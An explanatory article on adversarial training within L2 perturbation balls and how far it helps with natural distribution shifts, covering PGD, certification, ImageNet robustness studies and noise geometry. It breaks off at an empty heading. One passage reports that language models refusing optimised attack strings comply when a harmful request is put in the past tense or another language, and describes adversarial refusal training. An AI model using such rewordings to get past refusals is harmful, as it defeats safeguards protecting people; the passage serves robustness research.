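# Adversarial training within an L2 ball and the inputs models meet in use

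## Perturbation balls, adversarial training and distribution shift

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly, often too little for a person to notice, to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. Adversarial training, the standard defence, searches for the most damaging small change to each training example and trains the model on the changed example. A change usually counts as small if the straight-line distance between the original and altered inputs does not exceed a fixed radius, so the allowed inputs form a ball centred on the training example.

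Most inputs that models receive in use were not built this way. New photographs come from other cameras and places. Researchers call this a natural distribution shift, a difference between training and test data that arises from how people collected the data, not from artificial editing. Even without a shift, a user may word an ordinary request in a way that appears nowhere in the training set. How much adversarial training within perturbation balls helps with such inputs depends first on what the balls contain.

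### The norm, the ball and the min-max problem

An image reaches a neural network as a list of d numbers, so it is a point x in a d-dimensional space. A perturbation δ is a second list of the same length, which the attacker adds to the first. Its L2 norm is its ordinary length:

‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δ_d²)

The L2 ball of radius ε around x contains every point x + δ with ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε. The other widely used norm is L∞, the largest absolute entry of δ, whose ball is a cube. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes the shortest perturbation that changes a model's output from the most damaging one within a given radius. Adversarial training uses the most damaging one, which usually does far more harm than random noise of the same length.

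Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the method as one optimisation problem inside another. For an L2 ball it reads:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the model's weights, y for the correct label of x, L for the loss (a number that grows as the output gets worse) and E for the average over examples. The inner problem holds the weights fixed and looks for the worst perturbation. The outer problem adjusts the weights to keep the loss low even under that perturbation. If training brought the whole expression close to zero, no perturbation inside the ball could fool the model, whatever attack method was used. Because y stays the same while x moves, the trainer is assuming that every point in the ball has the same correct label as its centre.

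For a deep network nobody can solve the inner problem exactly in reasonable time. Trainers approximate it with projected gradient descent (the name comes from minimisation, although here the search climbs the loss). In an L2 ball it runs like this:

1. Start at x, or at a random point in the ball around it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest.
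3. Rescale the gradient to a chosen step length and add it to the current point.
4. If the new point lies outside the ball, multiply its perturbation by ε/‖δ‖₂, which brings it back to the surface.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times, then update the weights on the point reached.

Mądry and colleagues worked with the L∞ ball. Each gradient step moves every coordinate by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of its gradient, and the projection clips each coordinate separately.

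Such a search can miss the true maximum. To test how far short it falls, Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times around each of several test images from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). The runs ended at many different points, but the losses there were similar, with no extreme outliers. The researchers conjectured that an attacker who relies on gradients will not find much worse points, but acknowledged that isolated ones could exist. Their CIFAR-10 model classified 46% of test images correctly under the strongest attacks they tried, so in practice the expression stayed far from zero.

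### Why researchers chose a ball

Mądry and colleagues wanted the set of allowed perturbations to capture perceptual similarity between images. They treated a norm ball as a natural starting point and left richer notions of similarity to future research. The practical reason for using norms, according to Goodfellow (2018) in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, is that they are easy to implement and study mathematically.

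One number, the radius ε, defines the ball, and the projection in step 4 is a single multiplication. For a linear classifier, the search is unnecessary because the worst perturbation's effect has a formula. If the model scores an input as θᵀx + b, the worst perturbation in an L2 ball moves the score towards the wrong side by exactly ε‖θ‖₂. *Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* (2018) uses this formula as the starting point for its bounds.

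Balls also make certification possible. A failed search for a damaging perturbation is weak evidence that none exists, whereas a certificate proves that none exists or limits how much damage any perturbation can do. One common technique, randomised smoothing, adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to an input before the model classifies it. Two inputs at L2 distance d then produce overlapping distributions of noisy inputs, and the overlap depends only on d/σ. In *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2022) use the resulting bound, which is that the model's expected accuracy at the two inputs can differ by at most erf(d / (2√2 σ)), where erf is the standard error function. At d = σ that is about 0.38. The bound requires no knowledge of the network's internals. They note that most work on provable robustness has assumed a perturbation budget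 of the same size around every input.

### One photograph in numbers

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values across its three colour channels, each between 0 and 1. Adding 0.05 to every value makes the image slightly brighter and moves it by 0.05 × √150,528, or about 19.4, in L2 distance (ignoring values that hit the ceiling of 1). Turning three black pixels white in the original image instead changes nine values by 1 each, which moves it by √9 = 3.

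A radius of 3 is common when training on images of this size. *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020) trained classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, at nine L2 radii from 0.01 to 5, including 3. At that radius, three white specks fall just within the ball, while the slightly brighter photograph lies more than six times as far from the centre as the ball's edge. A uniform brightening stays within the ball only up to about 0.008 per value, or two grey levels out of 255. This is because the L2 norm sums over all coordinates, so a faint change to every coordinate can add up to more than a stark change to a few.

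A trainer could widen the ball, but the model would then classify unmodified images less accurately. In the same work, a ResNet-50, a standard image network, classified 75.8% of unmodified test images correctly after ordinary training, 62.8% after adversarial training at radius 3 and 56.1% at radius 5. A radius of 19.4 is nearly four times the larger of these.

### Which distribution shifts the method covers

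So far the ball has described what may happen to one input. It also describes a set of distribution shifts, and an exact theorem says which. Let P be the distribution of labelled examples, and let an opponent shift it by moving every example by at most ε, with its label attached. The distributions within the opponent's reach form an ∞-Wasserstein ball around P. A Wasserstein distance measures how far probability has to travel to turn one distribution into another; the ∞ version, W∞, records the longest single journey under the best possible arrangement of journeys. The theorem states:

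E_P [ max over ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y) ] = max over Q with W∞(P, Q) ≤ ε of E_Q [ L(x, y) ]

The left side is the quantity that adversarial training minimises, and the right side is the worst average loss under any permitted shift. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) credits the result to Gao and colleagues, who proved it for discrete distributions in 2017 and later for general ones. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2021) states it for a classifier with labelled data. One can keep labels fixed by setting the distance between examples with different labels to infinity, as Kumar and colleagues do in their own theorem.

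*Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* proves the equality in two steps. First, moving each example to the worst point in its own ball is a permitted shift, because no example moves further than ε. The average loss after this shift equals the left-hand side, so the right-hand side must be at least as large. Second, under any permitted shift, each point comes from an original example at most ε away, so the loss there cannot exceed the worst loss in that example's ball. Averaging over all points shows that the right-hand side is no larger than the left. The remaining technical details are that a worst point must exist in each ball, which a continuous loss ensures, and that a limiting argument is needed for moves whose length only approaches ε.

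The theorem covers, for example, a shift that moves all inputs by the same vector, provided the vector is no longer than ε. Brightening an entire test set by 0.05 also moves all inputs by the same vector, but that vector has length 19.4, so training at radius 3 gives no guarantee against it.

The budget applies to each example separately, so the guarantee is narrower than it may sound. If the limit of 3 applied instead to the average distance moved (a 1-Wasserstein ball), an adversary could brighten about 15% of the photographs by 0.05 and leave the rest unchanged. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* shows that, for convex losses, the worst shifts under an average budget move an ever smaller share of the data ever further. Any shift within the per-example limit is also within the average limit, but the reverse is false, so *Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* classes adversarial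 robustness as the less demanding property. Natural changes seem closer to the average case. Kumar and colleagues give the example of lighting and weather, whose effect on an image varies with time and place.

The guarantee covers a new collection of photographs only if each one can be paired with an old photograph of the same class no more than ε away. This is hardly possible with real photographs, because two pictures whose pixel values typically differ by 0.2 are already about 78 apart in L2 distance. A model may still do well on the new collection, but the theorem doesn't imply that it will. Researchers have to test for it, and the better tests compare the model's accuracy on the shifted data with the accuracy predicted from its performance on ordinary data.

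### Training set and population

The theorem holds for any P, and in practice P is a finite training set. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, separate two quantities that are easy to confuse. Write ℓ(x, y) for the worst loss in the ball around x, and q for the distribution from which the data come:

- empirical robust risk: the average of ℓ(x, y) over the training examples;
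- population robust risk: the average of ℓ(x, y) over all of q.

Training minimises the empirical risk in the hope that the population risk will also be low. Hu and colleagues give two reasons why the population risk can stay high. The search may fail to find the worst point in a ball, and the training examples may represent q poorly. They argue that work on language models has concentrated on the first problem and neglected the second. More search steps cannot fix the second problem, because the search never leaves the balls around the training examples.

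Even a new photograph from the same source as the training set, called an unseen in-distribution input, will usually lie outside every training ball, because different pictures are far apart. Any robustness the model has there comes from generalisation, meaning that the function it learned behaves near new examples much as it does near old ones.

There is some theory to suggest that robustness generalises less readily than accuracy. Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021), in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*, analysed linear regression with perfectly clean labels and Gaussian inputs. They split the error of the learned weights into a part a along the true weight vector and a part b at right angles to it. The ordinary risk is a² + b². With L2 perturbations of radius ε the robust risk becomes

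a² + (1 + ε²) b² + √( (8ε²/π) · b² (a² + b²) )

so errors at right angles weigh more as the ball grows. When the inputs have more dimensions than there are training examples, a model can fit the training data exactly and have a good ordinary risk, yet do worse on robust risk than a model that a penalty on large weights has kept from fitting exactly. The penalty shrinks b faster than it increases a. The authors saw a similar effect in small neural networks on cleaned MNIST digits, where stopping the training early improved robust accuracy. The proofs cover only linear models, so they make the effect plausible for deep networks without establishing it.

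The analysis also restricts the perturbations to directions that leave the right answer unchanged. This is easy in a linear model where the true relationship is known. With photographs and text, the trainer doesn't know which directions those are and can only keep the perturbations within the L2 ball.

### Three ways a ball can fail

A ball can leave out harmless changes, such as the one in the brightened photograph. Kumar and colleagues make the same point about visible colour shifts, whose L2 norm in pixel space is very large. A colour shift multiplies the red, green and blue channels by three factors, and they measure its size by the length of the vector of parameters that sets those factors. A shift that is very large in pixel space can be small by this measure, and they obtain guarantees for such shifts. The guarantees cover only the kinds of change that someone has described with parameters.

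A ball can also include changes that alter the right answer. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) replaced the goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple by a perturbation of L2 length 19, and a hermit crab with a strawberry by one of length 22. Random perturbations of the same lengths were imperceptible. A classifier that ignores every change within such a radius correctly ignores the noise but also misses the pineapple. If those lengths refer to pixel values between 0 and 1, a ball wide enough to include a brightening of 0.05 would also include the pineapple.

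Choosing the radius more carefully does not remove the conflict. For an image x, let ε* be the length of the shortest perturbation that changes the right answer. Some harmless changes to x are longer than ε*. A radius below ε* leaves them out, while a radius above ε* trains the model to keep its old answer on some inputs where the right answer has changed. Avoiding this would require a distance under which every input is closer to all inputs of its own class than to any input of another class. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as the classification task itself, because one could then label any input correctly by copying the label of its nearest labelled neighbour. L2 does not meet this requirement. Goodfellow found that an image of a handwritten digit can be closer in L2 to a digit of another class than to a noisy copy of itself.

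Finally, there can be too few centres. The ball around each training example may be reasonable, but the inputs that matter lie near none of the examples. Hu and colleagues describe language models that refuse an elaborately optimised attack string and then comply when the same harmful request is written in the past tense or in another language. These prompts are ordinary sentences that the training set did not contain, and nobody tuned them against a particular model. The ball around the original prompt also excludes such rewordings, so this problem can overlap with the first. The first problem calls for a set of a different shape around each prompt, while this one calls for more prompts.

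### Balls inside a language model

Words, unlike pixel values, cannot be changed by arbitrarily small amounts. However, a language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and looks up a vector for each one, called the token embedding. These vectors can vary continuously, so a trainer can place a ball around them and run the same gradient search as for an image. Almost none of the points in such a ball correspond to actual tokens. Putting a request into the past tense changes its tokens and often the number of tokens. When the number changes, no perturbation of the original embeddings can produce the new sentence, whatever the radius.

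The trainer can also place the ball deeper in the network, around its hidden activations, which are the intermediate results each layer computes from the output of earlier layers. A perturbation to these activations is called a latent perturbation. In transformers, the architecture of most current language models, it can be applied to the residual stream, the running vector at each token position to which every layer adds its result. People can look at an altered photograph and tell whether it still shows a goldfinch, but they have no comparable way to tell whether a shifted activation still represents the same request.

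The training goal also differs. An image classifier should keep the same label when its input is perturbed, while Hu and colleagues explain that a safety-trained model should avoid harmful output regardless of which prompt elicits it. The inner search therefore looks for the perturbation that makes a harmful answer most likely, and the outer step trains the model towards refusal at that point. This training still assumes a fixed y, since it treats every point in the ball around a harmful request as deserving a refusal.

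## 204 ImageNet models tested on naturally different photographs

If robustness inside a ball carries over to natural inputs, models that withstand small perturbations well should also do well on new, unedited photographs. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* with 204 ImageNet classifiers and 213 test conditions, a collection about 100 times larger than earlier ones.

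### The models and the photographs

Of the 204 models, 78 were standard models, trained on the usual ImageNet training set without particular attention to robustness. Another 86 had a robustness intervention, such as adversarial training, training on altered copies of images or a change of architecture. Thirty were trained on much more data than the standard training set.

Taori and colleagues used seven natural distribution shifts of three kinds:

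- **Dataset shifts.** Four test sets contain newly collected images of familiar classes. ImageNetV2 repeats the procedure that produced the original ImageNet test set. For ObjectNet, workers photographed household objects in their own homes, with varied backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. The other two consist of single frames from videos, called anchor frames: 1,109 in ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 2,530 in YTBB-Robust.
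- **Consistency shifts.** These use the same two video collections. Around each anchor frame there are up to 20 neighbouring frames that look similar to people, and a model fails if it misclassifies any one of them.
- **Adversarially filtered shift.** The makers of ImageNet-A downloaded many labelled photographs and kept only those that a ResNet-50 got wrong. Despite the name, nobody perturbed these images.

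People had reviewed the labels in these test sets, and other researchers had found that humans classify ImageNetV2 images about as accurately as those in the original test set. A good enough classifier should therefore lose little accuracy on the new sets.

For comparison, Taori and colleagues ran projected gradient descent against the models with four small budgets: L2 radii of 0.1 and 0.5, and L∞ radii of 0.5/255 and 2/255. They also measured accuracy on artificially corrupted images.

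### Effective and relative robustness

Accuracy on shifted images is a poor measure of robustness on its own, because a better classifier tends to score higher on both standard and shifted images. Taori and colleagues give the example of one model that scores 80% on the standard test set and 75% on the shifted one, and another that scores 90% and 76%. The second is slightly more accurate under the shift, but it loses 14 points while the first loses 5.

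To separate the two effects, they fitted a curve β to the standard models. For any accuracy x on the standard test set, β(x) is the accuracy on the shifted set that a standard model would typically have. The curve is a straight line once both accuracies are on the logit scale, where p becomes ln(p/(1 − p)). The effective robustness of a model f is its distance above the curve:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

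where acc₁ is accuracy on the standard test set and acc₂ accuracy on the shifted one. Suppose that standard models with 80% accuracy usually get 68% on the shifted set, and those with 90% usually get 80%. The first model in the example then has ρ = +7 points and the second has ρ = −4.

A positive ρ can still hide a bad bargain, since an intervention may lower both accuracies while leaving the model above the curve. Relative robustness compares the altered model f′ directly with the model f from which it came:

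τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f)

If the first model in the example were an adversarially trained version of the second, τ would be −1 point. The trained model would lose less accuracy under the shift than the original, but it would still be one point less accurate on the shifted photographs. Taori and colleagues consider an intervention useful only if both ρ and τ are positive.

The curve fits the standard models closely, with an r² (the share of variance it explains) of 1.00 on ImageNetV2 and 0.95 on both ObjectNet and the ImageNet-Vid-Robust anchor frames. The r² is lower, at 0.83, on the YTBB-Robust anchor frames, whose categories match ImageNet's less well.

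### Resistance to attacks and accuracy on new photographs

Among the non-standard models, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was almost uncorrelated with robustness to norm-bounded attacks (r = −0.05) and weakly correlated with robustness to image corruptions (r = 0.24).

In a further analysis, Taori and colleagues computed effective robustness under the attacks as well, and correlated it with effective robustness on each natural shift:

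| Natural shift | Average of the four attacks | L2 attack, radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | −0.04 | −0.05 |
| ObjectNet | −0.19 | −0.22 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, anchor frames | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| YTBB-Robust, anchor frames | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, worst nearby frame | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| YTBB-Robust, worst nearby frame | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| ImageNet-A | −0.12 | −0.11 |

An ordinary ResNet-50 classified 76.1% of the standard test images correctly and averaged 21.2% across the four attacks. Six ResNet-50s trained with both adversarial training and Gaussian noise each averaged between 43.6% and 62.8% under attack, two to three times the ordinary model's score. On ImageNetV2, however, their ρ lay between −0.45 and +0.23 points, so they did about as well as standard models with the same accuracy on the standard test images.

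Results on ImageNet-A follow a different pattern from those on the other test sets. Models less accurate than the ResNet-50 used to filter its images score close to chance (0.5%). Among more accurate models, each extra percentage point of ordinary accuracy comes with at least eight points on ImageNet-A. Taori and colleagues therefore fitted the curve in two pieces. They found no relation between ρ and robustness to either attacks or corruptions.

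### Video frames

The two high correlations in the table are for the consistency shifts. Adversarially trained models had an average ρ of 6.7 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 4.9 points on YTBB-Robust, their largest benefits on any of the seven natural shifts.

Taori and colleagues included these shifts as a natural counterpart to norm-bounded perturbations, and the two have the same structure. Each neighbouring frame shares a label with an anchor frame, which serves as the centre. A model passes if its answer stays correct when the input moves a short way from that centre, and adversarial training rewards the same behaviour. Neighbouring frames can still fall outside a training ball. Two frames of 224 by 224 pixels whose values typically differ by 0.02, about five grey levels, are 7.8 apart in L2 distance, well beyond the common training radius of 3. If real frames differ by that much,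 the models have learned to be stable beyond the ball.

Photographs in a new dataset are not small perturbations of the training images. A model can be very stable around every training image without having learned to recognise a chair from an unfamiliar angle. Stability helps keep the model's answer the same when an image changes slightly, but it does not ensure that the answer for a new photograph is correct.

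This also explains why the gain on video often had little practical value. For the consistency shifts, ρ compares a model's accuracy on the worst nearby frames with its accuracy on the anchor frames. Adversarially trained models lost less accuracy around each anchor but classified fewer anchors correctly. Among the ResNet-50s, average τ was −8.5 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust, where ordinary training gave better results even when only the worst frame counted, and −0.7 on YTBB-Robust.

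### Paintings, cartoons and sculptures

ImageNet-R is harder to reconcile with the main result. It contains renditions of 200 ImageNet classes, such as paintings and sculptures, which are very far from the training photographs in pixel distance. Taori and colleagues added it to their analysis after its release. One adversarially trained model reached ρ = 22.7 points and τ = 5.7 points, so it met both conditions for a useful intervention.

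The model also had layers designed to remove noise from its internal features, so adversarial training may not fully explain its result. It is one of three related models that did well on ImageNet-R. On ImageNetV2, the three had ρ between −0.11 and 0.58 points. Across the whole collection, the correlation between attack robustness and ρ on ImageNet-R was only 0.30.

Taori and colleagues left the reason open, but a plausible one is that adversarial training changes which features a model uses. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) found that adversarially trained models rely more on shape and on coarse, low-frequency patterns. A cartoon of a dog keeps its outline but loses the texture of its fur, so a preference for shape should help a model recognize it. That preference would help much less with a new viewpoint or an unusual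 background.

### More training data

Training on larger and more varied datasets was the only intervention that improved robustness on several natural shifts. On ImageNetV2, a ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes instead of the usual 1,000 had ρ = 2.1 points, and several models trained on a billion Instagram images had about 1.5 points. On ImageNet-R, the best models trained on extra data reached 29.1 points, though their training sets may have contained drawings and paintings.

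The gains were uneven, and usually small for the amount of data. A ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images, about 300 times the usual number, had ρ = −0.23 on ImageNetV2. EfficientNet-L2 NoisyStudent, trained with the same 300 million images, did the most to close the gap on that test set. Its accuracy fell by 7.5 points under the shift, compared with the drop of 8.6 points predicted from the curve.

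To test whether the amount of data alone mattered, Taori and colleagues trained models on between a half and a thirty-second of the ImageNet training images, and others on 500, 250 or 125 of its 1,000 classes. Accuracy changed but effective robustness did not. These experiments only shrank an existing dataset, so they cannot rule out an effect that begins at larger sizes. The result fits later work on CLIP, a model trained on images paired with captions. According to *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023), Fang and colleagues traced CLIP's unusual robustness mainly to the diversity of its training data. Varied data eases the shortage of ball centres in adversarial training, whereas a larger radius adds no centres.

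### Limits of comparing existing models

Taori and colleagues compared models that mostly came from other groups and differed in architecture, training data and training method. A correlation across such varied models can hide an effect or suggest one that does not exist. In their example of the second error, robustness to artificial brightening had a correlation of up to 0.56 with ρ on ImageNetV2, but a ResNet-50 trained on brightened images had ρ = −0.28, hardly different from the −0.36 of its baseline.

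The correlation on ImageNetV2 is also hard to interpret because ρ varies so little, with nearly all the listed values between −1.4 and 2.1 points. With 10,000 test images, random sampling of the images can shift a model's accuracy by about half a point, so some of the variation in ρ is noise, which pushes any correlation towards zero. The near-zero r is therefore less informative than the fact that strongly adversarially trained models stayed so close to the curve.

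The attacks were also weak by the standards of adversarial training, since the larger L2 radius was 0.5, a sixth of the common training radius of 3. The seven natural shifts are a small sample of the ways photographs can differ. Comparisons that hold the architecture fixed and vary only the adversarial training avoid some of these problems.

### Adversarial training and reliance on backgrounds

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, made such a comparison using 20 adversarially trained ResNets, which covered two architectures, L2 and L∞ balls, and five radii for each combination. They hypothesized that adversarial training makes models rely more on spurious features, such as a photograph's background, which correlate with the correct label in the training data but do not determine it.

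The argument starts with linear regression. Let some inputs be core features, which determine the output, and others spurious features, which are merely correlated with the core ones. Let σ be the ordinary root-mean-square error of a model with weights θ. For Gaussian data, the average worst-case squared error within a ball of radius ε is

(1 − 2/π) σ² + ( √(2/π) σ + ε‖θ‖ )²

Here ‖θ‖ is the L2 norm of the weights for an L2 ball and the sum of their absolute values for an L∞ ball. The worst perturbation of a linear model's input adds exactly ε‖θ‖ to the size of its error, so adversarial training penalizes both ordinary error and large weights.

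Adversarial training within an L2 ball can lead a model to rely on spurious features. Suppose a core feature and a background feature always take the same value in training. A model can put a weight of 1 on the core feature, or a weight of ½ on each. The predictions are identical, but the L2 length of the weights is 1 in the first model and about 0.71 in the second. Training favors the second model because an attacker has to spread a perturbation of fixed size over two features. If the background stops matching the object at test time, half of that model's prediction still comes from the background.

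With an L∞ ball, each model's absolute weights sum to 1, so splitting brings no advantage. Splitting does help if the background feature varies on a larger scale than the core feature, because a smaller weight on the background feature then has the same effect. Moayeri and colleagues confirmed both patterns numerically with two core and three spurious features. The theory assumes that core and spurious features are separate inputs, but in photographs they often are not.

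The experiments on images are mostly consistent with it. ImageNet-9 includes test images in which an object appears on a new background, taken either from another image of the same class or from a random image. The difference in accuracy between these two versions measures how much a model depends on the background. Nine of the ten models trained in L2 balls had a larger difference than their standard counterparts, compared with five of the ten trained in L∞ balls. Random backgrounds removed 18.9% of the accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained at L2 radius 5, compared with 9.7% for the standard ResNet-50.

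Results were similar on Waterbirds, a set of composite images. In 95% of its training images, land birds appear over land and water birds over water. Moayeri and colleagues trained only a new final layer for each network on this set. The gap in accuracy between typical and reversed pairings was larger than for standard models in all ten L2 cases and in six of the ten L∞ cases, and it grew almost steadily with the radius.

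Both tests use cut-and-pasted images. For natural photographs, Moayeri and colleagues used ObjectNet, which shows objects in unusual settings. Adversarially trained models kept a smaller fraction of their ImageNet accuracy there than standard models did. On artificially corrupted images, which leave the link between object and background intact, the fraction was about the same for all models. This contrast supports their explanation, but the fraction controls for ImageNet accuracy more crudely than Taori and colleagues' curve does. On a curve of that kind, less accurate models can be expected to keep a smaller fraction even without adversarial training, and the correlation Taori and colleagues found on ObjectNet was only −0.19. The evidence that adversarially trained models rely more on backgrounds is stronger than the evidence that this reliance greatly reduces accuracy on natural photographs.

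### Other comparisons on fixed architectures

Liu and colleagues tested 55 ImageNet models in 2023, including adversarially trained and ordinary versions of the same architectures. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on most of the shifted datasets, and pre-training on more data raised it. They compared accuracies directly, so their result concerns relative robustness (τ). It extends Taori and colleagues' finding of negative τ to newer architectures, including transformers.

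Norm-bounded training did help in some cases. Croce, Rebuffi and colleagues (2023), in *Seasoning Model Soups for Robustness to Adversarial and Natural Distribution Shifts*, point to AdvProp, which trains one network on both clean and adversarial images. The network has separate normalisation layers (which rescale its internal signals) for the two kinds of input, and uses the layers for clean images at test time. Such networks were more accurate than ordinarily trained ones on ImageNet and several of its variants.

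Taori and colleagues' results give a rough estimate of AdvProp's benefit. For EfficientNet models of sizes B3 to B7, AdvProp raised ρ on ImageNetV2 by 0.1 to 0.6 points over versions trained with automatically chosen image alterations. An AdvProp model also had the highest accuracy on ImageNet-R of any model without extra training data, at 57.8%, with ρ = 7.5 points. Adversarial examples can thus be useful as additional training data, at least when the network handles clean images separately, though the benefit on new photographs of the ordinary kind was small.

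Croce and colleagues instead proposed averaging the weights of several networks, each fine-tuned for robustness within a different kind of norm ball or for accuracy on clean images, and using a few images from the new distribution to choose the proportions. This can adapt a classifier to a known shift, but only after someone has collected examples of it.

### Whether adversarial robustness survives a shift

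All of these tests measured accuracy on unperturbed photographs, whereas *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) examined whether models that resist attacks on familiar images also resist them on unfamiliar ones. It tested 706 models on attacked images from 23 shifted datasets, eight of them natural and 15 artificially corrupted. The attacks used the same type of ball and radius as in training.

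Robust accuracy, the share of images a model still classifies correctly under attack, fell on shifted images by an average of 18 percentage points for CIFAR-10 models trained in L∞ balls, 20 for CIFAR-10 models trained in L2 balls of radius 0.5, and 27 for ImageNet models trained in L∞ balls. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in the main comparison lost more points than the least robust but remained ahead. It fell from 70.7% on ordinary test images to 44.4% on shifted ones, while the least robust fell from 43.3% to 25.3%.

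For most of the shifts, models' robust accuracy on ordinary images predicted their robust accuracy on shifted images, with a straight line explaining more than 90% of the variance. Li and colleagues extended these lines to a hypothetical model with perfect robust accuracy on ordinary images. They estimated that its robust accuracy on shifted CIFAR-10 images would be 66% with L∞ training and 71% with L2 training, and 43% on shifted ImageNet images. The exact figures deserve little weight because the extrapolation goes far beyond any model they tested. Still, the low slopes suggest that improving robustness on ordinary images would be an inefficient way to improve it on shifted ones.

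Robustness inside the ball therefore predicts robustness inside balls around new photographs, but not accuracy on those photographs. Li and colleagues found no evident correlation between robust accuracy on ordinary images and plain accuracy on shifted ones for CIFAR-10, and a weak one for ImageNet. Their result agrees with Taori and colleagues' and covers a larger set of adversarially trained models, but their shifted images include artificial corruptions and their analysis does not control for ordinary accuracy.

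A model can also be accurate on shifted data but not under attack. CARD-Deck, a method designed for corrupted images, produced a CIFAR-10 model with 83.5% accuracy on the shifted datasets, compared with 64.6% for a standard adversarially trained model. Under attack, the CARD-Deck model's accuracy on those datasets fell to 0.5%, and the adversarially trained model's fell to 30.2%.

Li and colleagues also tested ordinary images with different attacks, such as a larger radius, a different norm or a distortion outside any norm ball. CIFAR-10 models trained in L2 balls did worst under these attacks, losing 42 points on average. Robustness to one norm predicted robustness to another fairly well, but predicted robustness to several of the other distortions poorly or not at all.

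### Results from 2025

In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) tracked 231 models while fine-tuning a pre-trained vision transformer on new tasks. On Caltech256, a collection of everyday object photographs, accuracy under small L∞ attacks rose to about 25% after roughly 400 training steps and then fell to about 10%, while ordinary accuracy stayed high. In separate runs on DomainNet, which contains the same classes as photographs, sketches and clip art, accuracy on unseen styles rose and then levelled off, as ordinary accuracy did. The study shows that attack robustness and accuracy under natural shift followed different courses during ordinary training, but it does not test adversarial training, which none of the models had undergone.

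*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten methods for predicting accuracy on shifted data without labels, using 1,444 trained models and 29 shifted datasets. Most of the methods ranked performance well on artificial corruptions but generally failed on natural shifts, even though they could use the unlabelled test images. Measurements of robustness inside an L2 ball don't use those images.

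## Noise, fog, rotation and altered digits: what a ball around an image contains

New photographs differ from the training images in many ways at once, and nobody can say how large each difference is. When researchers alter an image themselves, for example by adding noise or rotating it, they know the size of the change and can compare it with the radius used in training.

### Random noise and the distance to an error

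Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, added separately to each of the n values in an image, has a typical L2 length of σ√n. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so noise with σ = 0.1 has a typical length of about 38.8. A training ball of radius 3 around the original image contains practically none of these noisy images, yet adversarial training often makes models better at classifying them.

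Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, explain this with a simple geometric picture. Imagine that a flat boundary separates the inputs a model gets right from those it gets wrong. If the model misclassifies a share μ of the noisy copies of an image, and μ is below one half, the distance from the clean image to the boundary is

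d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. Since Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, an error rate of 1% at σ = 0.1 puts the boundary 0.23 away from the image. The noise vector is more than 160 times as long as that distance.

The formula does not include the number of dimensions because only one direction leads straight to the boundary. Noise typically moves the image by about 0.1 in that direction. The rest of the noise is parallel to the boundary and cannot change the model's prediction. But an attacker can put the whole perturbation into the direction of the boundary.

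Training within a small L2 ball can therefore protect against random noise much longer than the ball's radius. If training moves the decision boundary from 0.23 to 0.5 away from the image, the error rate in the same noise falls from 1% to about 3 in 10 million. The noise has length 38.8, nearly 80 times the new distance to the boundary.

The formula assumes a flat boundary, which neural networks do not have, so Ford and colleagues checked how well it describes them. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the model had a 1% error rate, then used projected gradient descent to look for the nearest misclassified point. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the distance to that point was close to the flat-boundary prediction for most images. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model deviated most from the prediction. Its errors were farther away than its performance in noise would suggest.

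A theorem shows that if a model misclassifies a share μ of the noisy copies of an image, at least half of those copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error, whatever the shape of the error region. For example, if the error rate is 1% at σ = 0.1, at least half of the noisy images lie within 0.23 of an error. A model therefore has to make almost no errors on noisy images to be robust in balls around them.

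The converse of the theorem does not necessarily hold. Unless its decision boundary is roughly flat, a model may make no errors within a ball around the clean image but many beyond it. Ford and colleagues found that the adversarially trained MNIST model released by Mądry and colleagues did worse in Gaussian noise than an ordinary model, classifying 78.2% of digits correctly at σ = 0.3, compared with 96.9%. The adversarially trained model had apparently learned to turn each pixel black or white at a threshold, which cancels small changes to each pixel but not larger ones.

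### Small balls and common corruptions

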